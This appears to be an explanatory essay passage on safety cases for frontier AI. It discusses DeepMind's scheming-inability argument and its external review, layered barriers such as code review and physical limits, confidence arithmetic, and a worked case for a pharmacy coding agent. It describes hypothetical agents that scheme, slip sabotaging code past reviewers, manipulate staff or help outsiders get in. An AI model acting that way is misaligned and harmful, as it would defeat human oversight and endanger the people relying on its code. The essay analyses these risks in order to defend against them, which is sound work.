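Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models improved. An argument from deference can't be stronger than the argument that the advisers are trustworthy, so it mostly postpones the hardest question. Clymer and colleagues suggested a 0.1% chance of catastrophe while a system is in use as an example of an acceptable limit. If developers released 50 systems that only just met that limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5%.

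In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims the developer would reject. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. Six reviewers led by Stephen Barrett spent about four person-months examining the argument and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found no definition of "severe harm" and couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

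The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. Neither failure required concealment. Knight's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike losses exceeded it in Britain alone. Because both were accidents, they don't show that a saboteur would have got away with it, but they do show that one bad change can do enormous damage before anyone stops it. A saboteur could pass such a change off as a mistake.

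### Safe because tests found nothing

Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for AI usually start too late. A developer trains a model, tests it, finds nothing alarming and argues that the model is safe to release. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, they write, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Engineers test how an aircraft withstands bird strikes only after they have chosen its materials and worked out how its parts could fail. An AI developer could decide before training to leave out text about weapons, or not to build a model whose reasoning people can't read. It would then keep the safety case up to date until it retired the model.

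Like Kletz, they want developers to try to remove a hazard before controlling it. They also recommend the British principle that remaining risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This can be stricter than a numerical limit. A coding agent with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing harm would meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, but under the British principle the company would still have to halve that chance if it could do so for $500.

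An aircraft engineer can point to the beam that carries the load on a wing, but nobody designs a trained model part by part. Training sets the model's billions of numbers, and developers find out what it can do by testing it. For that reason *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends assurance that is "discovery-driven, continually updated".

The reply is right about the inside of a model, but developers still choose its training data, its tools and the checks around it. Those choices also affect what developers can conclude from a clean test. Suppose two coding agents each complete 300 test tasks without sabotaging any, and that an agent disposed to sabotage would do so in 1% of tasks, giving it about a 5% chance of passing. If the first agent's training led its developer to estimate a 1 in 10 chance of such a disposition, passing lowers that to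 about 1 in 185. If better training had already reduced the chance to 1 in 1,000 for the second agent, passing lowers it to about 1 in 20,000.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is hard to justify. Aircraft engineers have well-tested theories of how metal fails, but nobody has a comparable theory of which training methods produce saboteurs. Feakins and colleagues face this problem too. As an example of reducing risk, they cite a training method that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%, but the researchers got those figures by testing the trained models. For now, careful design can add to test evidence but can't replace it.

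### Whether arguing for safety distorts the evidence

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt (2025) objects to safety cases because he thinks researchers who set out to argue that a model is safe will reason badly, especially if their company would release the model anyway. He prefers a risk report, which collects the strongest evidence for and against danger, including incidents and broken commitments. Outsiders with no financial interest would then review it.

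In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

Greenblatt considers the counterargument that developers should bear the burden of proof. A company can hide evidence of danger or avoid looking for it, so it shouldn't go ahead just because nobody has shown that its system is dangerous. He agrees that developers should bear the burden, but expects them to respond with bad safety cases, and doubts that exposing the flaws would stop them. He would let a developer include a safety case in a risk report for others to criticise.

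Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case already gathers evidence about risk throughout development. That is a good defence of the ideal, but Greenblatt is predicting what companies under commercial pressure will do. Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators also review a "risk case" against the system, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Whatever the document is called, somebody needs to be responsible for finding its faults, and the developer needs to be willing to act on them.

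Writing a safety case can also make people examine their assumptions. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about assessing a deployed model, reports that when the researchers moved from hypothetical models to real ones, they had to find out exactly what security their company had in place.

### The robot company's numbers

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagined a company whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants programmers to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The researchers tried to write a safety case for this but had doubts they couldn't resolve. They then narrowed the question to whether the company should pay for more controls and evidence. None of them stood to lose money, so the exercise is only weak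 evidence against Greenblatt. But it does show that writing a safety case can lead to an unwelcome answer.

The case counts as unacceptable any loss over $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, over the whole life of the products that contain the agent's code. It then divides the probability of such harm:

| Source of unacceptable harm | Claimed probability over three months |
|---|---|
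| All sources | Below 1 in 10,000 |
| Human malice | Below 1 in 20,000 |
| No human malice | Below 1 in 20,000 |
| No human malice: the agent's mistakes | Below 1 in 40,000 |
| No human malice: the agent's scheming | Below 1 in 40,000 |

The smaller figures come from halving the larger ones. Barrett and colleagues give no derivation for the 1 in 10,000 and list the omission among the case's open doubts. A team member who examined the decision recorded that they did not understand the derivation at all, and that the decision depended on it.

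Halving is a reasonable way to divide an allowance, but it doesn't account for how likely each harm is. If mistakes are much more common than scheming, the company may find one claim easy to support and the other impossible. The shares also add up only if every possible accident belongs to exactly one row. When an accident has several causes, the case assigns it to the main one, but the researchers haven't tested this rule on such accidents, for example when an employee tricks the agent into scheming.

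The researchers divide scheming into harm through the robots' code and harm through the company's other systems, such as its finances. They allow the full 1 in 40,000 for harm through the code and give no number for harm through the other systems. If harm through the code reached that limit, any harm through the other systems would push the total over it.

Testing can't directly show that the chance of harm in a three-month period is as low as 1 in 40,000. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 120,000 such periods without harm, or 30,000 years, so it has to combine evidence about separate barriers. The safety case relies mainly on code review and on physical limits that the robots' software can't override. It still includes DeepMind's inability argument, which the researchers expect to remove.

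Suppose the agent is certain to try to slip dangerous code into a robot. If review misses 1 attempt in 200, and the physical limits fail to contain 1 dangerous fault in 200, the chance of harm from one attempt is 1 in 40,000, provided the two barriers fail independently. About 600 trials without a failure would support each 1-in-200 figure. A hundred attempts would raise the chance of harm to about 1 in 400, but if staff suspend the agent the first time they catch it, it will rarely get a second attempt.

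The researchers describe trials that would produce this kind of evidence. Testers would plant malicious code, some of it spread across two to five separate changes, and check whether different tools miss the same faults. They would compare reviewers who see the agent's explanation of its code with reviewers who don't, and set off a real alarm to time the shutdown. None of this evidence has been gathered yet. The trials would be hard to do well because the testers who plant the faults would have to be as good as the agent, which the case assumes writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer and knows the whole review process.

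### What the decision-maker has to understand

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that, because staff are in a hurry and AI can write much of a safety case, a company can now produce a polished one that nobody there understands. They want the decision-maker to show an understanding of the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why the company faces this decision rather than another. The robot company, for instance, might instead speed up its programming by training its staff.

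Understanding the argument here means being able to use it. The decision-maker should be able to trace its reasoning, explain it in plain words, predict how changes would affect it, find its weak points and say how to revise it. To test this, an expert could plant errors in the case for the decision-maker to find, or ask which claims would weaken if the company had half as many reviewers. Nobody can master every detail, so the decision-maker may rely on experts, but must record where and why, list what they themselves don't understand, and say whether the decision depends on it. For example, the head of product development needs to know how well code review works, but not how Gemini's network is built.

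A manager who understands the argument can notice when it stops applying, for example when the safety team starts using an agent that the company approved only for product code. The understanding doesn't itself make a robot less likely to crush somebody's hand. The researchers designed the tests but didn't try them out, so it is unknown whether people who pass them make better decisions. They also leave open how a chief executive could justify relying on a technical director, who relies on a research manager, who relies on the safety engineers.

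### How confident to be in the claim

A safety case can involve both a probability that the robots cause harm, such as "below 1 in 10,000", and a level of confidence in the argument for that figure, such as 95%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sunshine and such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, the 95% measures how far to trust the forecast.

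Both numbers matter to the people who work beside the robots. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 if the claim is true and 1 in 100 if it is false. With 95% confidence in the claim, the formula for argument error gives

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595

or about six times the claimed limit.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a method for writing and assessing such cases that deals with confidence in three stages. First, the writers of a case build an argument in which each step follows logically from claims that the evidence supports. They judge evidence by how much it changes their confidence. If a trial raises their confidence that review works from 94% to 95%, the trial contributed little, even though the final figure is high. Second, they search for defeaters and try to answer them. Third, they decide whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.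 The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the decision.

People can also put numbers on the doubts, but small doubts accumulate quickly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues looked at a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. If the writers are equally confident in each component and the components are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires

0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

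or 99.3% confidence in each. Adding up the doubts gives almost the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7% make 4.9%, and this method doesn't assume independence. An argument with 100 components would need about 99.95% confidence in each. As with the colliders, separate arguments for the same claim can help.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the totals mean little on their own, and recommend using them only to compare arguments or decide where to look next. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also report interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantifying confidence negatively and only one positively. A simpler approach is to count how many known defeaters the writers have resolved. But *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that this count doesn't show how much each resolved defeater adds to confidence. A case that resolves eight of ten defeaters may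 still be worthless if one of the other two invalidates the whole argument.

The robot company's case was too immature for anyone to assess confidence in it. The company's figure of 1 in 40,000 is a target, and nobody has estimated how likely the company is to meet it.

### One coding agent, two safety cases

Suppose a company makes the pharmacy software that blocks overdoses in 100 hospitals, and wants a coding agent to write its updates. It could make an expected-harm case like this:

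- **Claim:** over the next year, faults in the agent's code will cause fewer than 0.01 expected deaths across the 100 hospitals.
- **Setting:** this version of the agent updates only this software, and a human reviewer and a set of automated tests check every change.
- **Argument:** the agent will make 2,000 changes. One in 200 will contain a dangerous fault, and the checks will miss 1 in 100 of those. Each fault that reaches the hospitals will cause an average of 0.05 deaths. The total is 2,000 × 0.005 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.005 deaths.
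- **Evidence:** experts found ten dangerous faults in 2,000 trial changes. The checks missed six of 600 planted faults. Forty faults in earlier versions of the software caused two deaths.

A company could gather all of this evidence today. The deaths are the weakest part, because with only two to go on, the true average could easily be two or three times higher, which would take the total to the limit or past it. The case also has nothing to say about mistakes in the argument or failures missing from it. A fuller version would add four claims:

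| Added claim | Extra evidence it needs | Does the evidence exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| The total stays below 0.01 after allowing for argument error | Outside review, and a record of how often similar cases proved wrong | Some reviews, but no such record |
| Unforeseen failures add at most 0.001 deaths | A second search for hazards, and proof that staff would notice a new failure early | The methods exist, but few results for coding agents |
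| The agent has no way to change maximum doses or reach the hospitals' live systems | Inspection of its access, and attempts to get round the restrictions | The company can gather it |
| The reviewer and the automated tests don't share weaknesses | A record of which check missed each planted fault, including faults by expert saboteurs | Yes for ordinary faults, little for very capable saboteurs |

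The claim about unforeseen failures depends mostly on how the company releases updates. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance each year of an unlisted failure that would kill an average of 0.05 patients per hospital before staff noticed. If all 100 hospitals install each update at once, this adds 0.1 expected deaths, ten times the limit. If one hospital installs it first and its staff catch the failure, this adds 0.001. The company can plant harmless faults to test whether staff would catch such a failure. The 1 in 50 estimate is harder to support, but a second search for possible failures would help. When Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues compared the robot company's case with British guidance on untrustworthy employees, they found dangers missing from the case, including an agent that manipulates staff and one that helps an outsider get into the company's systems.

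The listed and unlisted failures now add up to 0.006 deaths. If a serious mistake in the argument would raise that to 0.2, the company has to show that the chance of such a mistake is below about 2%, and nobody has the records to support a figure that low. Outside reviewers found serious flaws in DeepMind's argument, but one review isn't enough to estimate how many flaws such reviewers miss.

The claim about access is that a hazard has been removed, and it is the easiest of the four to support. The company can store the maximum doses in a system that the agent has no connection to, and have testers look for a way in. It has to block access technically, because instructing the agent to stay out would only control the hazard. The agent will still be able to write a subtle fault, because its job requires the knowledge needed to write one.

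For the barriers, suppose the reviewer missed 60 of the 600 planted faults, the automated tests missed 60, and six of those faults got past both. If the two checks fail independently, we would expect six, which is a tenth of a tenth of 600. If 30 had got past both, the second check would add much less protection than its 10% miss rate suggests. The result covers only the kinds of fault that the testers planted. It would also stop holding if the company let the agent write the automated tests, because the agent might overlook the same problems in both the tests and the code.

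The company can't fill all these gaps alone, because some of the evidence is about the model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that makers of safety-critical parts for cars and railways tell customers how the parts can fail and under what conditions their safety claims hold. AI developers don't supply safety cases that customers can build on like this. DeepMind's argument was about use inside Google under Google's oversight, which the pharmacy company wouldn't have when it bought the model.

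Both versions of the case also go out of date. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that traditional assurance assumes a fairly stable product, stable evidence and changes that people manage, and that AI systems challenge all three assumptions. The robot company deals with this by letting an updated agent propose code but not merge it into the product until the agent has passed the checks again. If the pharmacy company did the same with an agent that changed every month and took two weeks to check, people would have to merge the agent's code for nearly half the year.
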